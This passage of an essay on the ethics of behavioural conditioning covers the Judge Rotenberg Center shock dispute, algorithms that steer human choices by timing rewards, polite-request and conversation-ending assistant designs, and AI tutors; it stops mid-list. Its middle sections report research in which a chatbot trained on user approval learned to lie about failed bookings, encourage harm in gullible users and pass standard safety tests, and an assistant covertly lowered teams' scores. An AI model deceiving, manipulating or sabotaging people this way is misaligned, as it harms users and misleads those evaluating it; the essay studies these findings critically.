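Behaviour analysts' professional rules exist partly because of a scandal at Sunland Miami, a residential centre in Florida for young people with developmental disabilities. In 1972, state investigators found beatings, public humiliation, restraint and solitary confinement there. They also found a token economy in disarray and staff who had not been trained to run it. The superintendent had praised the centre as a superb behaviour modification programme. He and several senior staff faced civil and criminal charges.

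At that time anyone could claim to practise behaviour modification, and the field had no code of ethics. In 1974 the American Psychological Association set up a commission, which recommended that behaviour analysts follow the ethical standards for psychologists. The Behavior Analyst Certification Board (BACB) began certifying practitioners in 1998, and most American states now require a licence.

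The board's current code, BACB's *Ethics Code for Behavior Analysts* (2020), has applied since January 2022. These are its main requirements on the points in dispute:

| Subject | What the code requires | Where it leaves room |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Analysts must explain the right to withdraw "at any time without adverse consequences" | A parent or other representative usually holds this right for a child |
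| Assent | Analysts must obtain it from clients "when applicable" | The code does not tell analysts what to do when a client withdraws it |
| Least restrictive procedures | Restrictive or punishing methods may follow only when "less intrusive means" have failed | A treatment team can also approve them without that step if it judges the client's behaviour riskier than the procedure |
| Basic needs | Analysts must protect clients' rights, follow the law and minimise harm | No standard on treatment mentions food, sleep or privacy |

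The BACB added its definition of assent in September 2021, after publishing its ethics code, according to its *Ethics Codes* page. Under this definition, assent "may be required" by a research committee or service organisation, which then decides how to assess it. A clinic without a policy requiring assent may therefore have few specific duties concerning it.

The BACB's previous code was slightly more explicit about basic needs. It required analysts to minimise rewards that might harm a client's health or that needed excessive deprivation to work. The current code folded this into a general standard on minimising risk. An analyst who withheld lunch today would very probably breach that standard, and might also break the law. But analysts have to infer this from the general standard, whereas *Wyatt v. Stickney* explicitly required hospitals to give patients an adequate diet.

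The board also has no jurisdiction over organisations. It can sanction a certified analyst, but it cannot close a facility.

### The Judge Rotenberg Center

The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Canton, Massachusetts, shows how far conditioning can go in a regulated field. Matthew Israel, a psychologist who had studied under Skinner, founded it in 1971. It houses children and adults with developmental disabilities and severe behavioural or emotional problems, and it is the only place in the United States known to use electric shock to condition them.

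The center has also made food depend on behaviour. In 2006, inspectors from the New York State Education Department, which was paying for many students there, reported that some students had to earn parts of their meals by avoiding target behaviours. The inspectors warned that this put the students' growth and nutrition at unnecessary risk. Patton had charged patients a token for a meal 40 years earlier, but they could earn the token by doing something. The center's students could lose food through behaviour they might not have been able to control.

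A resident wears electrodes on the skin, and a staff member uses a remote control to deliver a shock when the resident does something on a list of targeted behaviours. The manufacturer calls the device a graduated electronic decelerator. The shock is punishment by adding something unpleasant. But people have a right not to be hurt, so a programme that spares them pain only if they comply conditions them with something they were already entitled to. Nozick's slave, whose owner offers to skip the daily beating if he complies, is in the same position.

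Supporters defend the shocks as a last resort for people who might otherwise blind themselves or fracture their skulls. Disability Scoop's *Lawmakers Drop Plan To Ban Electric Shock Devices For Those With IDD* reports the center's position that 51 people were receiving "life-saving" treatment under plans a court had approved and monitored. Many of their parents agree. Goldiamond's case helps explain why a parent might, since the girl stopped banging her head after a few slaps and went back into restraints when the slaps stopped. If the only real alternatives were shock and permanent restraint, refusing shock would not obviously be kinder.

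Those may not be the real alternatives. Other facilities treat people with severe self-injury without shock, and in 2020 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, pointed to medication and positive behavioural support. The shocks also haven't always followed dangerous behaviour. In a letter quoted by Nonprofit Quarterly, advocates wrote that staff had shocked people for getting out of a seat, whispering or slouching. And the effect of the shocks lasts only while the person wears the device, unlike that of a dozen slaps that end the problem.

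### The fight over banning the shocks

Public pressure grew after 2012, when a court saw a video of a resident receiving shocks, in a case brought by his mother. According to RAPS, a regulatory professional society, a United Nations report in 2013 accused the center of violating the Convention against Torture. In 2014, most members of an FDA advisory panel called for a ban.

In 2016, the FDA proposed a ban on electrical stimulation devices used to reduce self-injury or aggression, and it adopted the ban in March 2020 (FDA, *Banned Devices; Electrical Stimulation Devices for Self-Injurious or Aggressive Behavior*, 2020). The same kind of device remained legal for other purposes, such as helping people to stop smoking.

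Because of that distinction, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., overturned the ban in July 2021 by two votes to one. It was the first time a court had struck down an FDA device ban (Walsh and Gibbs, 2021, *FDA Medical Device Ban Overturned For the First Time*). The majority held that the FDA could ban a device but could not ban one use of it while allowing others, because the law stops the agency from interfering in the practice of medicine. The judges did not rule that the shocks were safe or ethical. The full court declined to rehear the case that December (Disability Scoop, 2021, *Court Won’t Reconsider FDA Ban On Shock Devices For Those With Disabilities*).

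In 2022 Congress considered banning the shock devices itself but dropped the idea. That December it instead amended the law to let the FDA ban a device for particular uses, which removed the court's objection. The same year, members of the Association for Behavior Analysis International voted to oppose shock under any condition rather than accept it in exceptional cases under strict oversight. The vote broke clearly with the field's past, but the association doesn't license anyone and cannot stop the center from using shock.

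State courts have also allowed the shocks to continue. In 2023 Massachusetts' highest court left in place a decades-old settlement that limits the state's power to regulate the center's treatments. A judge must approve each resident's shock plan, so these residents have more formal outside review than the patients at Anna or the prisoners in START had. As in *Clonce*, the review controls how someone enters the programme but sets no minimum standard that the programme must meet.

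In March 2024, the FDA proposed a new ban on electrical stimulation devices, stating that they pose an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury (ACL, *FDA Proposes New Ban of Electrical Stimulation Devices*, 2024). The proposal drew more than 8,700 comments, and some members of the House of Representatives tried to limit the ban (Disability Scoop, *FDA Ban On Shock Devices For Those With Developmental Disabilities*, 2024). The agency then gave itself until the end of May 2026 to decide, but missed that deadline (Medical News, *As FDA misses deadline on electric shock ban, disability advocates speak out*, 2026). Harper (2026), in *FDA Misses Deadline to Ban Electric Shock Devices*, reports that 54 of 347 residents are still subject to the shocks.

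## Experiments in which algorithms steer people by timing rewards

Staff on hospital wards, in prisons and in therapy sessions decided when someone had earned a reward. Software can do this for thousands of people at once and adjust its decisions after every response. Several research groups have measured how strongly a program can steer people's choices by controlling little more than the timing of rewards.

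### Two options with 25 rewards each

Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, set out the task that most of this work uses. A person makes 100 choices between two options. After each choice, the person learns whether it earned a small reward, usually one cent, but not what the other option would have paid. The designer wants people to choose one option, the target, as often as possible, but must put exactly 25 rewards on each option. This limit prevents the designer from putting every reward on the target, so the designer can only choose when the rewards come.

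If nobody steers them, people show no preference between two options that give rewards equally often. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports a split of 49 to 51.

A shortened version shows how timing alone can create a preference. Suppose there are 12 rounds and two buttons, with four one-cent rewards on each, and the designer wants the player to press the left button. The player keeps pressing the same button until it gives no reward three times in a row, then switches.

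| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1¢ | – | – | 1¢ | – | – | 1¢ | – | – | 1¢ | – | – |
| Right | – | – | – | – | 1¢ | – | – | 1¢ | – | – | 1¢ | 1¢ |

A player who starts on the left wins in rounds 1, 4, 7 and 10. This player never misses three times in a row, so they press left all 12 times. A player who starts on the right misses three times, switches to the left in round 4, wins immediately and stays there, pressing left nine times out of 12. If half the players start on each side, 87.5 per cent of all presses are on the left, even though both buttons hold four cents. Most of the right button's money comes just after a win on the left, when the player has no reason to switch.

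A player who knew the schedule could collect all eight cents. The steered players collect three or four, and a player who chose by coin toss every round would average four.

Real people are less regular than this. A player who tried the right button in round 8 out of curiosity would get a cent and, by the same rule, keep pressing it until the end. A schedule fixed in advance cannot prevent that, but a program that tracks the player's choices can withhold the cent until the player has returned to the left button. Dan and Loewenstein call fixed schedules static and responsive ones dynamic.

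The full task allows about 6 × 10<sup>46</sup> static schedules, because the designer picks 25 of the 100 rounds separately for each option. That is too many to test on people, but a designer with a mathematical model of how people choose can search for the schedule that should work best. Dan and Loewenstein call this choice engineering, as opposed to choice architecture, which relies on rules of thumb from psychology.

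They tested static and dynamic reward schedules on a simulated player that followed Q-learning, a standard model in which the learner keeps a running estimate of how much reward each option gives and usually picks the option with the higher estimate. Putting the target's rewards first and the other option's last, as a rule of thumb might suggest, got the player to choose the target 55 per cent of the time. A static schedule optimised for Q-learning reached 64 per cent and a dynamic one 70 per cent. Static and dynamic schedules optimised for a different model of choice reached only 53 and 52 per cent, slightly worse than the rule of thumb.

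### A network that learned to place the rewards

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, avoided having to pick a theory of choice by letting a neural network learn one from data. They worked in three steps:

1. They trained a recurrent neural network, a kind that keeps a running memory of past events, to imitate people. It learned from 484 people who had done the task with no adversary involved, and it predicted each person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards.
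2. They froze this network and trained another, the adversary, to place rewards. The adversary learned by reinforcement learning, scoring each time the imitation chose the target. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many to run on real people.
3. They put the adversary to work on new people. The imitation network followed each person's choices and passed its summary of them to the adversary, which set the next rewards. The software enforced the limit of 25 per option.

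The 157 new participants were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They chose the target 70 per cent of the time. The adversary got the network that imitated people to choose it more often, 76.4 per cent of the time, so the network had not captured everything about how people choose.

Dezfouli and colleagues ran the adversary against simulated players to see how it worked. It typically began by rewarding the target repeatedly, then made those rewards less frequent to save some for later. Once the player had settled on the target, it used up the other option's rewards in rounds when the player chose the target and so didn't see them. If the player strayed, it briefly increased the target's rewards. Some simulated players tended to go straight back to the target after one unrewarded try of the other option. For them, the adversary placed the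 other option's reward in the round just after they had left it.

These tactics were specific to people. An adversary trained on Q-learning players got the model imitating humans to choose the target only 58.1 per cent of the time. Strong steering therefore needs good data on the people being steered. Companies that record the behaviour of millions of users have far more of this data than 484 people can supply.

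In another experiment, the adversary played a trust game with people. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it. The researchers tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. In an earlier run with 232 participants, people had invested more after generous repayments, so repayments worked as rewards. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings, tested on 209 people, repaid generously at first, then cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. A company that treats new users generously and cuts back once they have settled in would be following a similar pattern.

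Another adversary, trained to equalize the two players' earnings, narrowed the gap in a test with 155 people. The method can therefore benefit people as well as exploit them, depending on the objective its designer sets.

The remaining experiment is weaker evidence about conditioning because the adversary controlled what people saw rather than their rewards. Participants had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape but not when they saw a rare one, which appeared in a tenth of the 350 trials. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the adversary with data from 770 people and tested it on 139. The adversary raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 by changing when the rare shapes appeared.

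### The choice engineering competition

Dan and Loewenstein had meanwhile invited researchers to compete at the two-option task, to find out whether mathematical models could steer people better than psychological intuition could. The competition had separate tracks for static and dynamic entries. Dan and Loewenstein tested the entries on 3,521 Mechanical Turk workers, assigning each worker to one algorithm.

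Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that algorithms could steer people's choices by timing rewards. The most effective schedule came from CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia, and Exploration), a model that combines several tendencies in how people choose. That schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning and on intuition alone.

However, that verdict can only hold for the static track, because a dynamic entry based on intuition produced the largest bias in the competition. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the program, RaCaS, short for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick". The idea came from informal tests in the lab. According to *Behind RaCaS*, colleagues who tried early schedules kept saying they had worked out the logic. The team guessed that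 people would stay with an option whose pattern they could follow, even if it gave no more rewards.

RaCaS at first rewards every second choice of the target option, then every third, fourth and fifth, and more often again near the end. If the person tries the other option, the pattern stops until they commit to the target again. RaCaS places the other option's rewards where the person is unlikely to find them, or in the final rounds.

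People facing RaCaS chose the target over the alternative 69.8 per cent of the time. The two versions the team entered beat the best static schedule by 3 to 8 and 2 to 7 percentage points respectively (95 per cent confidence intervals). The team's own best static schedule reached about 64 per cent, which was not significantly different from the winner of the static track. Some of RaCaS's lead probably came from reacting to each person, which static schedules cannot do.

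The competition did not settle whether models beat intuition, because the winning design came from a model when designers had to fix everything in advance but from a hunch when the program could respond. RaCaS also did about as well as the adversary built by Dezfouli and colleagues, though on different participants. A company would not need advanced AI to steer people on a task this simple. Machine learning mainly removes the need for the right hunch, which could matter more where nobody knows what people respond to.

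It is also unclear why RaCaS worked. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues suggest that people find regularity rewarding in itself, but acknowledge that a feeling of control or a dislike of uncertainty could also explain the result. RaCaS also hid the other option's rewards, which would make that option look worse even without a regular pattern. People who rarely tried that option found few rewards there, so they tried it even less, which gave RaCaS more chances to hide the option's rewards.

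The steering cost people a little money. RaCaS participants found about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have found by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28, compared with 24.6 for the rest.

### Chatbots trained on users' approval

In all the experiments above, a researcher chose the target. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training can lead a chatbot to manipulate people without anyone choosing that as a goal. The researchers repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models.

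Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of retraining:

- In therapy-style conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft in users who wanted encouragement.
- When a booking failed because of an error, it learned to tell the user that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip.
- When users were unsure about something harmful, such as trying smoking, it left out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.
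- On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view.

It seems unrealistic that every user in the therapy setting would reward encouragement of this kind, so Williams and colleagues made only 2 per cent of the users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. They described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to identify them from these descriptions and encourage them, while still giving the other 98 per cent appropriate advice. The targeting still emerged when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

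An outside reviewer could easily miss this, because after training with 2 per cent gameable users, the model scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings but led it to try subtler ways of talking users out of booking.

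These results support Carroll and colleagues' warning about training on approval, but do not show whether longer training horizons make the problem worse. Williams and colleagues optimised over up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, which they attributed to unstable training.

The chatbot steered users by what it told them, not by timing rewards. Its conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the simulated users had no time to learn anything. Training conditioned the model rather than the users, with thumbs-ups as the rewards. The study is evidence that ordinary commercial training can produce a harmful target, while the two-option experiments show how well rewards can move people towards a target once there is one.

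### Real people and simulated ones

Williams and colleagues did not test their models on real users, which would have been expensive and, for conversations about drugs or violence, ethically questionable. They instead cite a 2024 user study by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human approval learned to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions.

*Learning to Lie* (2025) tested people working in teams with an AI assistant. The assistant behaved normally for ten rounds, then spent 15 trying to lower the team's score, using a model of how people made decisions. Thirteen teams faced an assistant whose model had learned from data, and their scores fell significantly below what their first ten rounds predicted. For the 12 teams whose assistant used a model based on psychological theory, the fall was not statistically significant. The sample was small, and the assistant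 gave advice rather than rewards, but the result suggests that modelling people first and then training against the model also works in a more natural setting than a choice between two buttons.

Language models seem to be poor substitutes for people, at least in the two-option task, although researchers might hope to use them to avoid the cost and ethical problems of human experiments. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model, which nearly always chose the first option in the first round and tended to stay with it after early wins. Their choices also varied far more between runs than people's did, probably because many runs got stuck on one option. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), which had 110 people do 100-round choice tasks, concluded that the models share human biases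 but learn differently. Testing a reward schedule on simulated users might therefore not show whether it would steer real people.

### How far 70 per cent carries over

Participants in the two-option experiments earned 40 cents for taking part and one cent per reward. They had no reason to prefer either option and little to lose by being wrong. Someone deciding whether to end a friendship or pay for a subscription already has preferences and has more reason to think about the choice. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which nudges (subtle changes to how choices are presented) had an average effect of only 0.04 standard deviations after correction for publication bias. RaCaS's effect was 1.16, but in a far more controlled setting.

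The 25-reward limit, by contrast, made steering harder than it would be for real companies, which rarely face such a limit. A companion app can respond warmly every time a user does what the company wants, and only then. The experiments measured how well a designer with limited rewards can steer people on a choice they hardly care about. The 70 per cent result therefore does not establish an upper limit for chatbots or predict how well they would steer people.

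The sessions also ended after 100 choices, so nobody knows whether the preference lasted. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish changing what people do from changing what they like, and argue that the first often leads to the second. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) simulated how this might happen with recommender systems. In their model of operant conditioning, a user's tastes move towards content that is better than expected and away from content that disappoints. They caution that the model needs testing on real data, and that most evidence for conditioning concerns behaviour rather than preferences.

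None of the two-option experiments coerced anyone. Participants agreed to take part, received their fee whatever they chose, and could earn rewards from either option. Ethics committees had approved the research. But participants did not know that a program was placing the rewards to influence them, and the program gave them a false impression of the rewards from the option it steered them away from. This makes the method closer to manipulation by trickery. It would be much closer to coercive conditioning if the program controlled something people were owed, for example if a benefits office timed its answers to claimants so that those who stopped appealing got their payments sooner.

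## Assistants that ask for courtesy or end abusive conversations

Some machines respond openly to how people treat them, unlike the programs in those experiments, which steered people toward hidden goals. The responses in four such designs, three from 2018 and one from 2025, range from a word of praise to ending the conversation.

| Design | What triggers it | What the person loses | For how long | Measured change in conduct |
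|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness features in Alexa and Google Assistant | "Please" or "thank you" | Nothing; polite users get thanks as well as an answer | Not applicable | None in the launch announcements |
| Eliza, an experimental voice assistant | A request without polite wording | The answer | Until the user asks politely | Adults said "please" more often |
| Shelly, a robot tortoise | Hitting, kicking or lifting it | Play with the robot | 14 seconds | Children abused it less than when it never hid |
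| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, two AI models | Persistent abuse or harmful requests, after several attempts to redirect the user | That conversation | For good, but the user can start another at once | None in the company's statement |

### Praise for saying "please"

The NZ Herald reported that parents had asked Amazon for a way to teach manners to children who use its voice assistant, Alexa. In January 2018, the research company Childwise warned that children used to barking orders at a device might become aggressive towards people, according to the BBC's *Amazon Alexa to reward kids who say*. Almost none of the children Childwise had talked to said they used "please" or "thank you" with their devices.

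Amazon (2018) announced Magic Word that April as part of a free set of parental controls. If a child says "please" when asking for the weather, Alexa gives the forecast and adds "Thanks for asking so nicely." Amazon was still offering the feature in 2021, when it launched its children's speaker in the UK. Rincon (2018) announced Google's version, Pretty Please, that November in *7 ways the Google Assistant can help you survive the holidays*. Google switched it on for everyone whose voice its speakers had learned to recognise, including adults. Polite requests would "often" get a pleasant reply, so the reward schedule was intermittent, though Google may only have wanted to avoid repetition.

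Lifehacker Australia pointed out that both assistants still answer curt requests. A child who never says "please" gets the same forecast as before, so the praise is an offer whichever baseline is used.

Stricter versions came close to release. *Excuse Me, Robot* (Williams, Grollman and colleagues, 2020) reports that Amazon first developed a mode in which requests failed unless they included "please". The Next Web's *Google Assistant puts an end to impolite queries with ‘Pretty Please’ feature* (May 2018) previewed an optional setting that would keep Google Assistant silent in response to impolite requests. The toymaker Mattel planned a speaker called Aristotle that would obey only requests containing "please", but dropped the product. An Amazon spokeswoman told the BBC that child development experts had advised against withholding answers because it "is not useful with kids and doesn't work".

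### An assistant that refused rude requests

*If You Ask Nicely* (Lange, Spliethöver and colleagues, 2018), a University of Bremen study, tested the stricter approach on 20 adults. Its fictional assistant, Eliza, rejected impolite requests. When a user bluntly asked about the weather in Paris, Eliza asked them to be more polite instead of giving a forecast. It did answer "Would you please tell me how the weather will be in Paris?"

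Most participants complied and said "please" significantly more often. But many said afterwards that Eliza was not entitled to politeness, or criticised its attitude or its refusal to help. Williams, Grollman and colleagues suspect that people said "please" mainly to avoid the annoying rebuke. If so, this was negative reinforcement, which taught people how to get Eliza to help without persuading them that they owed it politeness.

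So withholding answers can work, at least on adults in a short experiment, though it also caused some resentment. Amazon's experts were talking about children, who may react differently, but neither company's announcement shows that praise works better.

### Whether the word brings the manners with it

A designer who wants users to be polite has to pick a sign of politeness that a machine can detect, and "please" is the obvious choice. In *Fresh Start*, Wen, Hanson and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of requiring people to say it. Their 69 participants passed food orders to Pepper, a humanoid robot, then told human teammates where to deliver them. To get the robot's attention, each participant had to start with one of three phrases: "Hey Pepper", "Excuse me Pepper" or "Pepper please".

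People who had to say "Pepper please" phrased only 27 per cent of their instructions to the robot indirectly, for example as "could you…", compared with 68 per cent after "Hey Pepper" and 74 per cent after "Excuse me Pepper". The likely reason is grammatical, since "Pepper, please" leads naturally into a command. Whether that is ruder depends on how much indirectness matters, and "Pepper, please make a cheeseburger" would offend few people. Still, the required word displaced another form of courtesy that most people were already using.

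The same requirement did seem to affect how people spoke to each other. Participants in the "please" group used the word in 46 per cent of their instructions to human teammates, compared with 14 per cent in the "Hey" group. They were no more likely to phrase those instructions indirectly. The task took only five to seven minutes, so they may only have been carrying over a phrase they had just been repeating.

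Evidence that rudeness to machines spreads to people is weak. In a University of Washington study (2021), an animated character taught 22 children aged 5 to 10 to say "bungo" to restore its normal speed whenever its speech slowed. Every child learned the routine. When their parents then spoke slowly, 68 per cent of the children tested said "bungo" to them, often as a joke. When a researcher did the same, only 18 per cent said it, and many waited politely. For adults, BYU's *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?* (2019) reports a study of 274 people that found little reason to worry.

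The study tested a nonsense word rather than an insult, and one laboratory visit cannot show what years with a voice assistant might do. But if children keep their manners towards machines separate from their manners towards strangers, the case for these features is weaker, because rudeness to Alexa would do other people little harm and children might never extend the politeness they learn from Alexa to other people.

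### A tortoise that hides

*Designing Shelly* (Ku, Choi and colleagues, 2018) describes a large robot tortoise built to discourage children from abusing robots. Several children can play with Shelly at once. It has lights in its shell and can wiggle its head and limbs. When its sensors detect a child hitting, kicking or lifting it, Shelly pulls in its head and limbs and stops responding. The researchers told the children about this rule beforehand.

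Hiding is a brief punishment by removal, and its effect depended heavily on how long it lasted. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Robotic Tortoise Helps Kids to Learn*, children abused the robot significantly less when it hid for 14 seconds than when it did not hide. When the team cut the time to 7 seconds, abuse increased because children enjoyed making the tortoise hide, so hiding acted as a reinforcer instead of a punishment. At 28 seconds, they got bored and left.

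Choi told IEEE Spectrum that earlier robots had failed to reduce abuse with spoken warnings or by moving away, because such reactions made people curious to see more. Eliza's scolding succeeded, seemingly because it got in the way of users who wanted a weather forecast. A child who hits a robot, however, may be trying to get a reaction, and a scolding provides one.

When Shelly hid, children who wanted to keep playing added to the pressure by complaining to the child who had hit it. This probably helped, but it worked because everyone lost the toy when one child misbehaved, much as Fairweather's patients could lose a pass because of someone else in their group. The injustice to the other children was small, since Shelly hid for only fourteen seconds.

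Choi hoped that the children had learned not to abuse other robots either, but the team did not check.

### Claude's way out

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat apps. Its announcement, *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), gives a different kind of reason from those given for the other three designs. Anthropic developed the feature primarily as part of its work on potential AI welfare, the possibility that a model has experiences or interests that people could harm. It said that it was "highly uncertain" whether Claude has any moral status, and that it was looking for easy precautions to take in case Claude does. It added that the feature had some relevance to alignment and safeguards, but did not say that it wanted to correct users.

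Anthropic based the decision partly on tests before release. Claude Opus 4 showed a strong preference against harmful tasks and a pattern of apparent distress when users sought harmful content, and it tended to end such conversations in simulations where it could. Anthropic's examples of harmful requests included sexual content involving minors and help with large-scale violence. The tests show consistent behaviour but can't establish whether the model felt anything.

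Claude may end a chat only after several attempts at redirection have failed and there is no hope of a productive exchange, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic directs it not to end a chat when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

The user can't send further messages in the ended conversation, but can start a new one immediately. Other conversations on the account are unaffected. With a few clicks, the user can also go back to an earlier message, edit it and continue from there, which preserves most of the work in a long conversation.

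Claude's ability to end abusive conversations is a weak way to condition anyone, because someone who enjoys insulting Claude can go straight back to doing so. They might even enjoy provoking it into ending the chat, as children enjoyed provoking the robot Shelly when it withdrew for 7 seconds. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* reports that a journalist tried to trigger the feature soon after its release, but Claude kept chatting.

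### A rule for users in 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic went further and prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models in its usage policy. The rule took effect on 12 November. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, quotes the company as saying the rule applies only in extreme cases, where users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". Ordinary frustration, disagreement, dark fiction and research on models remain allowed.

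Accounts differ on what can happen to someone who breaks Anthropic's rule against cruelty toward Claude. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, says the policy is enforced mainly by ending the conversation and does not explicitly mention banning users. Slashdot's *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude* (2026) says repeated cruelty could lead to account restrictions. Both could be true, because a company can restrict accounts for breaking its policies without listing the penalty beside every rule.

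The change matters even if Claude ends chats just as it did before. In 2025, Anthropic presented the feature as a way for Claude to leave a bad conversation. Now the company also forbids some conduct and uses the same feature to enforce the prohibition. The new rule also affects the baseline, since people who are cruel for no purpose can hardly claim that Anthropic promised to keep serving them, though people whom Claude wrongly judges to be cruel still can.

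Goa notes that Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, has publicly rejected the premise behind the feature, that AI could be conscious. A company that shares his view would need a different justification, such as protecting users from their own bad habits. Amazon's and Google's 2018 features encouraged better habits but did not end conversations.

### Setting a boundary or teaching a lesson

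Supporters of these designs can compare them to the boundaries people set with each other. A receptionist hangs up on an abusive caller to escape the abuse, not to improve the caller's character. Hanging up achieves that even if the caller goes on to shout at someone else, whereas a lesson fails unless the caller changes.

By this test, Claude's 2025 feature is a boundary, at least in its stated purpose, and Shelly is a lesson. Eliza is also a lesson, because users must behave as its designers want before they get an answer. Even a feature intended as a boundary can condition people if they change their behaviour to avoid triggering it, and Anthropic has not said whether Claude's users do.

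The comparison with a receptionist is imperfect because receptionists can suffer and Claude may not be able to. SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) distinguishes three possible beneficiaries of the new rule: the model, the person being cruel, and everyone else, including future models trained on records of how people treated earlier ones. If the model has no welfare, only the benefits to the other two can justify the rule. Being cruel to a chatbot may well make some people crueller, but the studies of "bungo" and of adults' manners provide little evidence of this, and neither tested sustained cruelty. The welfare argument needs less evidence because a small chance of preventing suffering may justify a precaution that takes users a few clicks, though it would less easily justify a more burdensome one.

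Critics object to a company deciding how people may talk to a product. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) describes a dispute over user control and whether software should be treated like a person. This objection is fairly weak against a rule that covers only repeated, purposeless cruelty, but much stronger against Eliza, which withheld a weather forecast from people who were only brisk.

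A more practical objection is that the machine will sometimes be wrong, partly because of errors in speech recognition, and that its mistakes will affect some users more than others. Amazon had to adjust Alexa to respond to "Awexa" for children who could not yet say the letter L, and some adults in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had to repeat themselves because the robot had not understood them. A child whose "please" is unclear misses only a compliment with Magic Word, but would have got no answer from Aristotle.

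Wen and colleagues note that the preference for indirect requests to robots appears mainly in Western, English-speaking settings and did not hold in Korean. A system that treated indirectness as politeness could therefore penalize people for following the conventions of their own language. A system that required courtesy might also penalize an autistic user who writes bluntly, or someone with Tourette syndrome who swears involuntarily at a voice assistant.

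Users who are distressed but in no danger are harder to protect. Someone who has just lost a job or a parent may spend an hour raging at a chatbot, but Anthropic's exception covers only imminent risk of harm, and it works only if Claude detects that risk. The requirement to try redirection first gives distressed users some protection. But according to Goa, Anthropic has published no figures on how often Claude ends chats, so outsiders cannot tell whether distressed users are among those it cuts off. Users who think Claude made a mistake can send feedback to Anthropic, but this is not a review by someone outside the company.

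Alberts (2024), in *Designing Social Actors*, argues that how a system treats a person matters even when its aims are benign. This is a reason to judge these designs by more than what they withhold. A chatbot that scolds a grieving user for being abusive before ending the conversation withholds the same thing as one that ends it quietly, but it also humiliates the user.

### What would make these designs coercive

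None of the four designs is coercive as built, because each withholds something minor or easy to replace, and people can leave. Fairly small changes could make them coercive.

Suppose Anthropic blocked new chats until the user apologised to Claude. Access would then depend on a statement the user might not believe, and people would soon learn to type it without meaning it, as Eliza's users probably did with "please". A block that expired after an hour might delay the user longer, but it would not require them to say anything. Requiring an apology would be irritating and faintly absurd for someone who could use another chatbot. It would be coercive if the user had paid for the service, had not broken its rules and could not reasonably do without it.

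Another danger is extending the loss from one conversation to the whole account. An account may hold months of work and a paid subscription. Losing all of that over a mistaken judgement is much worse than having to open a new window, particularly if the only appeal is to the company that made the mistake. Whatever Anthropic decides about ending individual chats, it could reduce this danger by letting users export their work and having a person review any account restriction.

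The third is to make access to something essential depend on the same rule. Eliza withheld weather forecasts in a laboratory. If it controlled the lights, heating and telephone of a disabled person living alone, the same demand for "please" would be coercive, because the person may have no other way to turn on the heat. Even Magic Word would become coercive in that home if Amazon revived the mode it abandoned. Shelly, a robot tortoise, isn't essential, but a hospital might use a similar robot to help children through painful procedures. A frightened child who hit it would then lose comfort when they most needed it.

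## AI tutors that withhold answers

Some chatbots for students are designed to withhold answers they could easily give, because working something out usually teaches more than reading the solution. The refusal is meant to benefit the student who asked, much as LM's arrangement at Nevada State Hospital served a goal of her own. Eliza, by contrast, withheld a weather forecast to make people polite, and Claude ends abusive chats mainly as a precaution for Claude's own sake.

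A tutor has to give a student enough help to get unstuck while leaving something to practise. Education researchers call this problem the assistance dilemma, a term that *StudentSim* (2026) credits to Koedinger and Aleven in 2007.

### How a tutor mode works

A tutor mode is often just an ordinary chatbot with written instructions that the student does not see. A good example is GPT Tutor, which Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. An early version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, prints the instructions for a problem in which students had to find the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. They told the model to proceed roughly as follows:

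1. Ask what the student has done so far and where they are stuck, and give no help until they answer.
2. Start with as little information as possible, for example by asking what they know about the slopes of parallel lines.
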